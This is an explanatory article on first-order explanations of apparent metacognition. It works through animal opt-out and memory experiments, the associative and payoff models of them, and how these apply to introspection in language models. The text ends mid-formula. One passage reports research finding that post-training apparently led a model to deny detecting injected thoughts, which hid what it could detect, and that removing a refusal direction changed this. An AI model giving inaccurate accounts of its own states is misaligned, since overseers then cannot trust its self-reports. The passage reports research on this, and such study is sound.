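# First-order explanations of apparent metacognition in language models

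## What a first-order explanation is

Metacognition is the capacity to monitor and adjust one's own thinking. A student appears to show it when she skips an exam question and returns to it after answering the ones she feels confident about. She could have skipped it for several reasons. The question may be about treaty dates, and she has lost marks on questions about dates all year. She may have noticed that she had been staring at the page for a minute. Perhaps no answer came strongly to mind, and her strongest impulse was to turn the page. Or she may have thought, "I don't remember this." She represents her own state of mind only in the last case.

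Psychologists studying animals and AI researchers studying language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) face the same ambiguity. Both use opt-out tasks, in which the subject may decline a trial or pass it on. A subject that mostly declines the trials it would have got wrong looks as if it knows what it does not know. A first-order explanation is that the subject is responding to something other than its own lack of knowledge.

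A first-order state represents something about the world or the task, such as that a tone is high or that the answer is Paris. A second-order representation, or meta-representation, represents something about another of the system's own states, such as that its answer was a guess. A first-order explanation accounts for apparently metacognitive behaviour using only first-order states and learned responses.

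"Order" here concerns what a state is about, and has nothing to do with its place in a chain of command. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, a philosopher and a psychologist who doubt that monkeys have metacognition in the demanding sense, give a pair of examples. The thought that the left-hand line is longer is first-order. The thought that I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer is higher-order. They complain that comparative psychologists sometimes call a process metacognitive merely because it controls other processes. Attention controls perception, and nobody counts attention as metacognition. They do allow that a second-order representation can be crude. A walker who thinks "that might be dangerous" about a dark shape in the forest is thinking about a bear without recognising it as one, and an animal could perhaps represent its own uncertainty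 in a similarly dim way. Still, it would have to represent it. (What makes one state a representation of another is a question on which philosophers disagree.)

Most of the disputes concern the difference between being uncertain and representing one's uncertainty. Carruthers and Williams accept that people opt out of hard trials because they are uncertain, but deny that awareness of the uncertainty must play a part in the choice.

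Some first-order explanations are simple. An associative explanation appeals only to learned links between stimuli, responses and rewards, as when the student has learned that date questions go badly. Others involve a good deal of thought. In Carruthers and Williams's own account, which is about risk, the subject imagines each available action, anticipates how it will turn out, and picks the one that feels best. The student pictures herself writing an answer, expects no marks for it, pictures turning the page, and prefers that. She has planned ahead without thinking about her own mind. Carruthers's earlier commentary, *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, gives a first-order explanation for memory. Suppose a subject must decide whether to take a test on a picture it saw a moment ago. It could follow the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is whatever a memory image shows.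 A person who had followed that rule might explain afterwards that she took the test whenever she could recall the picture, even though the rule was about the screen and not her memory.

None of this stops anyone from using "metacognition" as a name for a kind of behaviour. In the functional sense, it is behaviour that tracks and adapts to the quality of the system's own performance, whatever mechanism produces it. The prefix tempts people to read more into the word. As the philosopher Proust (2019) notes, "meta" suggests a representation about a representation, and on that reading a subject would need concepts such as knowledge before it could have any metacognition. The psychologist Robert Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, works with the broad sense and sets four criteria for a laboratory demonstration, which the exam illustrates:

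1. There is a primary behaviour that an observer can score for accuracy or efficiency. Here it is the student's answers.
2. That score varies. If she got everything right, her skipping would have nothing to track.
3. There is a secondary behaviour from which an observer can infer monitoring or regulation, such as skipping a question or spending longer on a chapter.
4. The experimenter checks explicitly whether the two correlate. Were the skipped questions the ones she could not answer?

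Hampton thinks the check is strongest when the experimenter controls what the subject knows, for instance by leaving some material out of the training and seeing whether the subject skips questions on it. By his count, monkeys, dolphins and rats had all met the four criteria, but pigeons had not done so reliably. Researchers use "metacognition" more loosely for language models. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), finds no consensus on a definition and notes that many papers use the term for a model that simply reviews and revises its own output.

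### Public cues and privileged access

A subject can meet all four criteria by quite different routes, and Hampton's most useful distinction is between private and public ones. In his example of a private route, a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. You would try to retrieve it and reply according to whether you succeeded, a check nobody else can make for you. In his example of a public route, a friend asks whether you could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology. If you are a psychologist, you would say yes, probably correctly, before hearing the question. You would base this on your training, your record with such questions and what six-year-olds tend to ask. Your friend knows all of that too, and could judge your chances about as well as you can.

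A public cue is information about difficulty that an outside observer could also use, such as the similarity of two stimuli or the topic of a question. Privileged access is the use of information about one's own states that an observer cannot recover from the input alone. Hampton divides the possible mechanisms of apparent metacognition into four classes, ranging from learned associations with features of the test to introspection, and argues that in animals, which cannot give verbal reports, researchers can infer privileged access only by ruling out explanations based on public cues.

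The imagined observer's success depends on how much information they are given. Hampton's friend knows both your career and the request, and would do better than an observer who had only the wording of the request. A well-informed observer may succeed in an experiment where an ignorant one fails, so a claim of privileged access is always relative to a particular observer.

Hampton points out that a private sense of how strong a memory is might come to control behaviour by the same rules of learning as a light on a panel. A subject could learn to decline when its memory feels weak just as it learns to decline when the light is red, so a private source does not imply an exotic mechanism.

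### Two conditions for introspection

Two questions apply to any apparent case of metacognition: where the information comes from, and what the state that drives the behaviour is about. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) turns these questions into two conditions that an experiment must meet to establish introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states beyond what the input provides. The second is second-order computation, meaning that the report comes from meta-representations, which represent something about the first-order states that do the task. The paper's examples of meta-representations are "my normal representation was manipulated" and "my answer was produced by guessing".

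A judgment can meet the condition of privileged access without meeting the other condition. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a film review, for example, is favourable. A language model derives its verdict from its internal states, since it has nothing else to compute with. But no one concludes that the model introspects on its representations of sentiment, because the verdict is about the review.

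One could fairly object that the sentiment example involves no privileged access, because anyone can read the sentiment off the review. A better example is a review so mixed that readers disagree about it, and a model that leans towards "favourable" for reasons found only in its internal numbers. An outsider with only the review could not predict the model's verdict, which now depends on something private but is still about a film.

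The dissociation also holds in the other direction. The student may think "I never remember dates, so I won't know this one", which is a thought about herself, but base it on evidence that her teacher also has. Singh and colleagues recognise a family of theories on which people generally know themselves by the same kind of inference they use on one another. They set these theories aside as easier to satisfy and not what excites people about introspective machines, and focus on a dedicated capacity to inspect one's own states.

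The capacity to represent one's own internal states has been compared to reflection in programming languages. Any program uses the values it holds in memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on those descriptions. Language models always use their internal states, and the open question is whether they also represent them as a reflective program does. Highly accurate reports cannot settle this, because a first-order process, which only uses its states, can produce the same reports as a second-order process, which also represents them. Experiments in which the two accounts predict different results can help, together with evidence about how the system works inside.

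### What a language model is

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write a sentence, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the text is a multiple-choice question, a researcher can measure the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to D. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) calls this implicit confidence and contrasts it with explicit confidence, which the model states in words ("I'm 70% sure"). In the evidence the paper reviews, implicit measures are consistently better than explicit ones at separating right answers from wrong ones.

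Entropy turns the spread of the probabilities into a single number. For answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is low when one answer has most of the probability. If each of four options has probability 0.25, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four options. If one option has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

Entropy measures how spread out a model's answer probabilities are, and it is easily mistaken for self-knowledge. The probabilities are about the answer, just as a forecast of a 50% chance of rain is about the weather. A model could decline whenever no answer gets much probability, without representing that it is uncertain. But someone who saw only the question could at best guess at the spread. So a model whose refusals follow its entropy may have privileged access but no second-order representation,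 and this combination causes the most trouble in practice. Steyvers and Peters suspect that models and people differ in this way. Human confidence, on the usual view, rests on a separate reassessment of the representations behind a choice, and Steyvers and Peters suggest that language models may not make such a reassessment unless a prompt asks for it.

To turn text into probabilities, a language model computes internal numbers called activations, or hidden states. Almost all current language models are transformers, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, its input embedding. A stack of layers then updates these lists. Each layer reads the current lists and adds two contributions to them, one that mostly moves information between positions in the text and one that transforms the information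 at each position. Every layer therefore computes on internal states. Singh and colleagues stress that this alone does not make any of those states second-order, because the term concerns what a state is about, not what feeds into it.

Researchers read a model's activations with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property from those internal numbers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings. A probe might predict, from the activations at the end of a question, whether the model will answer correctly. Its success shows that the activations contain the information but not that the model uses it, so Barez and colleagues want an intervention on the activations before anyone draws a conclusion about mechanism. Probes can also stand in for Hampton's friend. If a probe that sees only the input embeddings predicts some fact about the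 model as well as the model's own report does, the report need not have drawn on anything private.

Finally, training affects how reliable a model's statements about itself are. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) describes its two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens of books, web pages and code. The resulting base model continues text, and may well continue a question with another question. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on a much smaller set of example dialogues, then adjusting it towards answers that human raters, or a model of their preferences, score highly. Nobody checks the model's statements about its internal states against those states during post-training.

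Šekrst searched the training text of two families of small open models for stock denials of consciousness. The phrases were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the fine-tuning dialogues. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. The models she studied had at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial systems, so the result may not carry over to them in detail.

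Something similar does occur in a larger model. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a pattern representing a concept to the activations of Gemma 3 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, and asked it whether it detected an injected thought. It reported one in 10.8% of the trials that had an injection. When the researchers removed the direction in its activations that drives refusals, that rate rose to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from none to 7.3%. Training can therefore shape a model's denials as much as its positive reports. In this case, post-training had apparently taught the model to deny having inner states, and the denials hid much of what it could detect.

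Training can also make self-descriptions generic. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models gave similar accounts of how they would behave, and that each model's account predicted other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own. It suggests that the models had learned from text how AI assistants generally behave. Such a model is in roughly the same position as Hampton's psychologist with the six-year-old's question, since an outsider could have given the same answer about it.

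## The dolphin and monkeys that declined hard discriminations

In 1995 the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues published the first experiment on metacognition in a nonhuman animal, a bottlenosed dolphin whom Smith et al. (2019) call Natua. On each trial Natua heard a tone and touched one of two paddles. The left paddle was correct for a tone of 2,100 Hz and the right paddle for any tone from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. A correct touch earned food, and a wrong one usually brought a timeout, during which he could earn nothing. A 1,200 Hz tone is easy to tell from a 2,100 Hz tone, but a 2,090 Hz tone is less than a tenth of a semitone below 2,100 Hz, and Natua tended to respond to tones that close as if they were 2,100 Hz.

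Once he had learned this, the experimenters added a third paddle. Touching it cancelled the trial and replaced it with an easy one, a 1,200 Hz tone. Natua could therefore earn the most by answering when the tone was easy and passing when it was hard, and he mostly did. He rarely touched the third paddle after low tones, and touched it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, put the peak in his use of it 14 Hz from 2,100, about an eighth of a semitone. Around that point he chose the other two paddles about equally often and his accuracy fell to chance. He also slowed down and wavered after hard tones, whereas after easy ones he swam at the paddles so fast that his bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics.

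Researchers then found the same pattern in monkeys. In a 1997 experiment, rhesus monkeys saw two rectangles of randomly lit pixels and judged whether they were equally dense. The experimenters kept adjusting the difference in density to keep the task hard. Two monkeys declined most often at the border between Same and Different, and their pattern of responses correlated at 0.98 with that of six people. In a 2006 experiment, two rhesus monkeys judged whether an array had more or fewer dots than a central number, between 3 and 7, which never appeared on the screen. They declined most often when the dot count was close to that number.

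*Formal models in animal-metacognition research* (Smith, Zakrzewski and Church, 2015) describes a macaque called Murph who sorted boxes of pixels into sparse and dense over about 3,000 trials. The boxes came in 60 densities, with the border between levels 30 and 31. Murph declined most often near that border. People often show the same pattern, and they say they declined because they felt unsure.

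### Hampton's four mechanisms

The dolphin, Natua, met all four of Hampton's criteria for metacognition in the broad, functional sense. Hampton points out that this establishes little about the mechanism, since any of his four classes of mechanism could have led Natua to choose the third paddle.

One explanation is an environmental cue association. Difficulty varied with pitch, so Natua could have learned that tones in a certain range lead to bad outcomes and that the third paddle is the best response to them. Researchers test for this by changing the stimuli and seeing whether the behaviour carries over immediately. Hampton suggests a new task in which the dolphin must distinguish 3,100 Hz from tones of 2,200 to 3,099 Hz. A dolphin with a general ability to detect hard trials should start declining near 3,100 Hz immediately, while one that had learned about particular tones would have to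 find the bad range again by trial and error. Cues can also come from outside the task, such as a noise in the room that distracts the animal and so tends to precede mistakes.

A behavioural cue association works the same way, except that the animal produces the cue itself. Animals are often slower on trials they get wrong, so slowness could become a signal to decline. Hampton thinks it safer to say that Natua was slow because he had no response ready, and may then have used his slowness as a cue, than to say that he wavered because he knew he was uncertain. Experimenters can control for this by making the animal choose whether to take the test before it sees the test, so that hesitation over the test cannot guide the choice.

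When animals make their choice after the test, they may be using their own slowness as a cue. In one experiment, monkeys answered and then bet video tokens on their answer before learning whether it was right. They bet more after easy trials, and they continued to do so when they moved from a perceptual task to a memory task, so cues from particular stimuli cannot explain the pattern. But slow answers went with errors and with small bets. Hampton points out that slow answers probably signal difficulty in both tasks, so the monkeys could have relied on slowness in both.

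More recent evidence suggests that monkeys can use this cue but normally do not. In the wagering experiment of *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance*, response time predicted the monkeys' wagers only when the researchers disrupted one area of the prefrontal cortex.

The response competition explanation needs no learned signal of difficulty. All three paddles were available to Natua at once, and he could touch only one. An easy tone produces a strong tendency to touch the left or right paddle. A hard tone produces only a weak tendency to touch either, so he touches the third. Hampton draws a comparison with rats in a maze. A rat that knows where the food is goes straight there and explores little, while a rat that doesn't know wanders about, which a generous observer might describe as a search for information.

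Researchers can exclude response competition by offering the opt-out before or after the test rather than alongside it, but many experiments offer the two together. In one, experimenters hid food in one of several opaque tubes, and rhesus monkeys bent down to look through the tubes mainly when they had not seen where the food went. Hampton thinks the monkeys were unlikely to be relying on environmental or behavioural cues, because any tube could hold the food and they had few trials on which to learn. But response competition could still explain the result, since a monkey that knows where the food is may reach for it before looking.

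The remaining class is introspection, in which a private state such as a feeling of uncertainty prompts the animal to decline. This class has no experimental control of its own. Such a feeling could also act as a learned signal, so even introspection does not require a second-order representation. He finds all four mechanisms possible for both the dolphin and the monkeys that judged pixel density.

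### How learned payoffs produce the same curve

An associative explanation has to produce the whole curve, with declining concentrated where the animal is near chance. Simple arithmetic shows that it can. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, an error costs 1, and declining earns 0.2 because an easy trial follows. If the animal answers correctly with probability p, its average payoff for answering is

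p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This exceeds 0.2 only when p is above 0.6. The table works through five tones, with probabilities invented for illustration.

| Tone | Chance of being right | Average payoff for answering | Payoff for declining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 Hz | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 2,000 Hz | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 2,060 Hz | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Answer |
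| 2,086 Hz | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.20 | Decline |
| 2,100 Hz | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Answer |

The animal needs only a stored value for each response at each pitch, which it raises after food and lowers after a timeout, and a tendency to make the response with the highest value. It will then decline wherever its chance of being right is below 0.6, although nothing in it represents that chance or the number 0.6. Because its hearing is imprecise, the same tone will sound slightly different each time, so its rate of declining will form a smooth hump across pitches, like Natua's, rather than jumping at the threshold. An animal that assessed its own confidence, and declined whenever that confidence fell below 60%, would produce the same hump.

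More generally, if an error costs c and declining earns s, the animal should decline when

p < (c + s) / (1 + c)

Several experimenters removed the reward for declining because they worried that animals declined to get it. In the 2006 dot-counting experiment, a monkey that declined got only the next random trial, and it still declined mostly on the hard ones. The formula shows how learned payoffs could still explain this. If declining earns nothing and an error loses twice what a correct answer earns, declining is the better choice whenever p is below two thirds.

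Smith and colleagues reply to explanations of this kind that, in many of these experiments, an animal that declined every trial would never earn anything. Declining brings the next reward sooner only if the animal picks out the hard trials, and they argue that this requires some way of monitoring difficulty or the risk of error. They are right, but a stored payoff for each tone is one way to track the risk of error, and it represents something about the tone rather than the animal's own mental state.

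### The published models

In 2008, Smith's group built one of the first formal models of this kind as a criticism of its own earlier methods. The group assumed that the tendency to give each answer is strongest at the stimulus that earned rewards for it and falls off exponentially on either side, while the tendency to decline is the same for every stimulus. On each trial the simulated animal makes whichever response is strongest, so it declines in the middle, where both answers are weak. The model reproduces the pattern in some of the perceptual experiments.

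*Metacognition in animals* (Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti, 2009) bases its model on rewards instead. It fits the model to an experiment in which rats judged whether intervals of 2 to 8 seconds were shorter or longer than 4 seconds. A correct answer earned a full reward and a wrong one earned nothing. On some trials the rats could decline and take half a reward for certain. In the model, the animal perceives each interval with some random error, has learned the average reward for each response at each perceived duration, and picks the response with the highest average.

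This version of the model never declines, because even a pure guess is right half the time and earns half a reward on average, which is no worse than the certain option. The modellers therefore added risk aversion, which is well documented in animals. Many prefer a guaranteed two units of food to a gamble between one and three. If a reward of size A feels like A raised to the power c, with c below 1, then half a reward feels more than half as good as a whole one. The value of c that best fitted the rats was 0.46, which makes half a reward feel about 0.73 times as good as a full one, so the simulated rat declines whenever its chance of being right is below about 73%.

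The simulated rats passed both of the usual behavioural tests for metacognition. They declined more often on harder trials, and they were more accurate when they could decline than when they had to answer. This gain in accuracy appeared at every duration, while the real rats improved only at the hardest one. The model also predicted less declining at the easy ends of the range than the real rats showed. Jozefowiez and colleagues concede that the model may be hard to apply to cases where a monkey transfers a confidence judgment from a perceptual task to a memory task, because the two tasks have no obvious stimulus in common.

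They do not think such a failure would support metacognition, though, because inferring a special faculty from the failure of existing models is an argument from ignorance. They say that proof would require a model that includes metacognition and fits the data better, and that no such model existed.

Smith, Zakrzewski and Church have since fitted an associative model to Murph's data. It had two adjustable numbers, one for how steeply the tendencies to answer "sparse" or "dense" fall off towards the middle densities and one for the constant strength of the tendency to decline. It matched the 180 proportions in his data (three responses at 60 densities) to within 0.02 on average. They then described a rival model, also with two adjustable numbers, in which the monkey sets a lower and an upper criterion. The monkey answers "sparse" when a box looks sparser than the lower criterion, "dense" when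 it looks denser than the upper one, and declines in between. They present this as a model of uncertainty monitoring, and complain that editors have rejected papers because an associative model fitted the results. A distinguished colleague told them that seeing such a fit had turned him against the idea of animal metacognition.

A good fit does not identify the mechanism. In the associative model, the strength of declining crosses the strengths of the two answers at two points, which divide the densities exactly as two criteria would. The criterion model can therefore reproduce any curve that the associative model produces. This also weakens the criterion model as evidence for anything second-order. A rule such as "decline if the box looks between level 28 and level 32" is about how dense the box looks. Calling the two cut-offs confidence criteria adds an interpretation that the curve cannot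 support or refute.

### Delayed and rearranged feedback

If curve fitting cannot separate the accounts, experimenters can try to block the associative learning that the payoff explanation requires, in which the animal connects an outcome with the stimulus and response that led to it. Smith, Redford and colleagues tried this in 2006 in *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals*. Their monkeys sorted boxes into sparse and dense for a whole block of trials with no feedback. At the end of the block, the monkeys received all their rewards together, then all their timeouts, so that no reward or timeout was tied to a particular box.

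One of the two monkeys still declined selectively. The density scale had 26 levels, and Sparse was the correct answer up to level 13. When he chose to answer, this monkey was right 95% of the time at level 6 and 24% at level 13, yet he declined equally often at both. With the payoffs of the worked example, answering would be worth 0.90 on average at level 6 and −0.52 at level 13. An animal that had learned those averages would never decline at level 6 and would always decline at level 13.

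The monkey's own dividing line explains his choices better. He switched from mostly answering Sparse to mostly answering Dense at about level 9, so he misjudged many boxes just below the true border. He declined most often at level 9, and less often the further a box was from that level in either direction.

Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond Stimulus Cues and Reinforcement Signals*, also varied the task. They gave monkeys and people a series of different discriminations, again with delayed and rearranged feedback. A monkey trained on sparse and dense boxes might next judge whether lines were short or long, or whether ellipses were round or flat. What it had learned about pixel density would not help with some of these tasks. The monkeys still declined the hardest trials, and Couchman and colleagues concluded that low-level association could not explain this behavior and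 that the animals were monitoring their decisions.

Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, responded with a simulation. In such models, the animal keeps a value for each pairing of stimulus and response and updates it as it receives rewards and penalties. Le Pelley reports that simple reinforcement learning reproduces the key results of Couchman and colleagues, along with several others that researchers had presented as problems for associative models.

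The design of the earlier, 2006 experiment suggests how this could work. When the successful monkey started a new task, he briefly got immediate feedback on the easiest boxes at either end of the scale. An associative learner could develop a strong tendency to answer Sparse at one end and Dense at the other, and each tendency would weaken as the boxes looked less like the ones that earned rewards. Somewhere in the middle, both would be at their weakest and about equal, and a constant tendency to decline would be stronger than either. The monkey would then decline most often at his own dividing line, even if he had learned nothing about his errors near the true border. The equal rates of declining at levels 6 and 13 are therefore evidence against his having learned the average payoff at every level, but not against his tendencies having spread inwards from the easy boxes. Response competition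 also remains possible, because the monkey could answer or decline at the same moment.

### Results that associative accounts explain poorly

Some results are still hard for associative accounts to explain. The 1997 experiment with pairs of rectangles mixed several overall densities, so no particular density signalled a hard trial. Difficulty depended on the relation between the two rectangles. An associative theorist can reply that this relation is itself a stimulus. Smith and colleagues object that the word "stimulus" then stops meaning anything, since nobody would call it stimulus control if an animal reported being unsure whether a proof of God's existence was circular. This is a fair complaint about strictly associative explanations. But a first-order explanation is still possible, because a monkey that declines when two rectangles look neither clearly the same nor clearly different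 is still responding to the rectangles.

Pigeons are excellent associative learners, yet they have not reliably shown the full pattern, even when experimenters rewarded them with food for declining. Smith and colleagues argue that if association easily produced the pattern, pigeons ought to show it. Jozefowiez and colleagues point out that in memory tests pigeons do decline more often after longer delays, without becoming more accurate on the trials they accept. They suggest that pigeons attend to the length of the delay at the expense of the signals that go with being right. They add that a simple lack of metacognition would not explain why pigeons decline more often as difficulty rises.

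The most telling result comes from six capuchin monkeys. Beran, Smith and colleagues (2009), in *The Psychological Organization of “Uncertainty” Responses and “Middle” Responses*, gave them two versions of the sparse-dense task. In one, the monkeys could decline boxes of intermediate density, and in the other, they could classify the same boxes as "middle" for a reward. They quickly learned to use the middle response but hardly ever declined.

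The researchers then made declining more valuable. They lengthened the timeout after an error to 90 seconds, in which a monkey could have completed up to 30 trials, and removed the easiest boxes. If an error loses the monkey 30 correct answers and declining loses it nothing, then by the formula above, declining is better whenever the chance of being right is below about 97%. Five of the six capuchins still essentially never declined. The sixth did, perhaps because he had alternated between the tasks so much that he had come to treat the two responses as interchangeable.

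A monkey that had learned which response was best rewarded at each density should have coped with both versions, so this is evidence that rhesus monkeys do something that capuchins find difficult, though it is less clear what. The middle response earned food directly, while declining earned only the next trial, so the two versions differed in their rewards as well as in any demand for self-monitoring. Capuchins may have found it hard to learn the value of a response whose only benefit was avoiding a timeout.

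Specialists have mostly moved away from the purely associative view. The 2024 review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports a consensus that low-level associative learning cannot fully explain the behaviour, but finds that no existing experimental design entirely rules out non-metacognitive explanations. In *Metacognition as discrimination*, Basile and Hampton (2014) agree with much of Smith's criticism of the associative models, but doubt that his alternative helps to specify a mechanism. They propose treating metacognition as a discrimination problem, in which researchers try to find out which signal controls the animal's choice. Carruthers and J. Brendan Ritchie (2012) accepted that conditioned responses to stimuli cannot explain the findings as a whole, though Carruthers's own risk-based account is still first-order.

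## The monkey that declined memory tests before seeing them

Many of the experiments so far offered the animal the test and the opt-out together, which left response competition open. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, avoided this by making two rhesus monkeys decide whether to take a memory test before they could see it. The psychologist Jonathon Crystal writes in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (2019) that the field came to regard this design as the gold standard. Each trial had four steps:

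1. A clip-art picture appeared on a touchscreen.
2. The picture disappeared and the monkey waited through a delay.
3. On two thirds of trials, the monkey could then choose between taking the test and declining it. On the other third, it had to take the test.
4. If the test went ahead, the picture reappeared among other pictures. Touching it earned a preferred food, and touching any other picture earned nothing. Declining the test earned a less preferred food for certain.

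A monkey that can tell when it has forgotten should do better on the tests it chooses than on compulsory ones. Suppose it remembers the picture on 60 of 100 trials and guesses among four pictures on the other 40. If every test is compulsory, it will get 70 right on average, 60 from memory and 10 by guessing. If it declines 30 trials at random, it will be right on about 70% of the rest. But if it declines 30 of the trials it has forgotten, it will take 70 tests and get 62.5 right on average, or about 89%.

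These numbers are invented, but Hampton found a similar gap. Crystal illustrates it with one of the monkeys, which was more accurate on the tests it chose than on the compulsory ones, particularly after long delays. The monkey also declined more often as the delay grew longer.

### What each part of the design excludes

The monkey chose before the test appeared, so no pictures competed with the option of declining. It also could not use its hesitation over the pictures as a cue.

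The compulsory tests help to rule out the length of the delay as the monkey's only cue. Delay is a public cue, since an observer could also use it to predict that the monkey will forget more after a longer wait. A monkey that relied only on delay could not tell, among trials with the same delay, on which ones it had forgotten the answer. At any single delay, it would therefore do no better on chosen tests than on compulsory ones. If it does better, it must be using something that varies between trials with the same delay.

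That could be its memory or a noise in the corridor that distracted it while the picture was showing. Hampton therefore included trials with no picture, so that the monkey had nothing to remember while the room and the delay stayed the same. He also tried delays that were new to the monkeys, so they could not have learned what to do after each one. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, ran further tests in which monkeys had to transfer their use of the opt-out to new conditions. According to the 2024 review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, monkeys in such tests tended to decline after longer delays and when they had seen no picture.

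A missing picture is a public cue, because the experimenter can also see that the screen is blank. Washburn and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the screen alone and disrupting memory with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses magnetic pulses from outside the skull to interfere with brain activity. The review reports that one monkey still used the opt-out properly when the pulses disrupted its memory, and concludes that this rules out external cues. But a monkey can presumably feel a pulse, so the conclusion follows only if pulses that spare its memory do not make it decline the test.

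### A model with a fading memory

Hampton's results at first persuaded Crystal. He and Foote adapted the design for rats, and took their results to suggest that rats, too, have some knowledge of their own cognitive states. Jozefowiez and colleagues modelled the data from this rat experiment.

Crystal changed his mind when he read the 2008 paper by Smith's group. Its model, with a constant tendency to decline, produces both more declining on hard trials and greater accuracy on chosen tests. Crystal and Foote applied it to Hampton's experiment by assuming that the memory of the picture fades exponentially. After a delay of t seconds, its strength is

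S(t) = e^(−kt)

where k sets the speed of forgetting. The monkey takes the test if S is greater than the constant strength of declining, D. With k = 0.05 and D = 0.3, chosen here for illustration, the two are equal after about 24 seconds. The monkey would take the test after shorter delays and decline it after longer ones.

If some memories start out weaker than others, the monkey will decline tests of the weak ones more often at any given delay, so it will be more accurate on the tests it chooses. If there was no picture, there is no memory to compete with D, and the monkey will decline the test. Crystal reports that the model predicts how Hampton's monkeys responded to new delays and missing pictures, and that Le Pelley's associative model also reproduces the main results.

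However, an outsider who knows the delay and the picture can only estimate how strong the monkey's memory is on a given trial. So on this model, the monkey has privileged access in the sense used here, but without second-order representation. The memory is about a picture, and its strength influences the choice without the monkey representing that strength.

### Tests of several hypotheses at once

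Researchers have also added controls to the task in which monkeys look into opaque tubes for hidden food. The general search hypothesis is that a monkey looks around until it sees food and then takes it, without consulting its memory. In a study of free-ranging Japanese macaques, experimenters made looking take more effort. Most of the monkeys cut down on looking, but only when they already knew where the food was. A monkey that always searched until it saw food should have cut down whether or not it knew where the food was.

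The same study tested response competition with peanuts and carrots. If a monkey looks only because its urge to grab a particular tube is weak, then a more attractive food should strengthen the urge and reduce the looking. None of the monkeys showed this pattern.

In 2015 Basile and colleagues examined seven hypotheses about how rhesus monkeys succeed at memory-monitoring tasks. According to the review, they ruled out the six other than memory monitoring and concluded that monkeys use the strength of their memory as a discriminative cue, a signal an animal has learned to use in choosing a response. Memory strength also drives the choice in Crystal and Foote's model. Basile and colleagues call the result memory monitoring, while Crystal calls his model non-metacognitive, so their disagreement here is largely about the name.

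Hampton (2019) goes further and argues that some monkey metacognition appears to rest on introspection of private mental states. The kinds of evidence he uses, described above, can establish that the source is private, but they do not show that the monkey represents its memory as a memory.

More recent work has examined whether monkeys rely on working memory, which keeps something actively in mind through a delay, or on familiarity, the recognition that comes from seeing it again. A monkey that chooses before the test appears cannot use the familiarity of the test pictures, so Hampton's control removes some useful information along with the competing responses. Consistent with this, Brown and colleagues found in 2019 that monkeys judged less accurately before the test than during it.

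Nasrini, Dove-VanWormer and Hampton (2025), in *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, compared metamemory for familiarity and working memory in six monkeys. In training, they adjusted the delay for each monkey until its accuracy was between 45% and 70%, so that there were plenty of both successes and failures to predict. The monkeys judged their memory accurately both during the delay and at the test, whether the task favoured working memory or familiarity.

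### Misplaced confidence

If monkeys rely only on the strength of their memories, their confidence should not change unless their memories do. But in 2017 Ferrigno and colleagues showed monkeys a picture with high or low contrast, had them pick it out later, and let them bet on whether they would succeed or had succeeded. The contrast affected the monkeys' bets but not their accuracy. People similarly judge that they have learned words in large type better than words in small type, even when they remember both equally well.

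Psychologists explain the human mistake by fluency, the ease with which a person processes something. The 2024 review treats the monkeys' mistake as further evidence of metacognition because it resembles the human one. However, contrast is also a public cue. A monkey that had learned to associate clear pictures with rewards could bet more on them without assessing its memory. The result counts against a pure memory-strength account, but it does not show whether the monkeys based their bets on the look of the picture or the ease of processing it.

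Beran and Friedlein (2025), in *Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency*, found no such effect. They began with 17 capuchins and five rhesus monkeys, but four capuchins failed the training. The monkeys saw a picture, waited ten seconds, and tried to pick it out from four. They bet either just after seeing the picture or at the end of the delay. A high bet brought four pellets for a correct answer and a 30-second timeout for an error, while a low bet brought two pellets or a 10-second timeout. In the last phase, the monkeys were right 75.9% of the time on clip art and 28.4% on a set of similar red shapes, where chance was 25%. Yet 12 of the 15 monkeys still in the study bet high on at least 90% of all trials, and two others almost always bet low.

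Beran and Friedlein suspect that remembering a picture while placing a bet was too much for the monkeys. They conclude that the result reflects a metacognitive limitation, at least in this type of task, but caution that it could be an artefact of their design. The payoffs give a reason for that caution. Let p be the chance of being right, q = 1 − p the chance of an error, and T the length of a trial in seconds without any timeout. The average number of pellets per second is

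high bet: 4p / (T + 30q)

low bet: 2p / (T + 10q)

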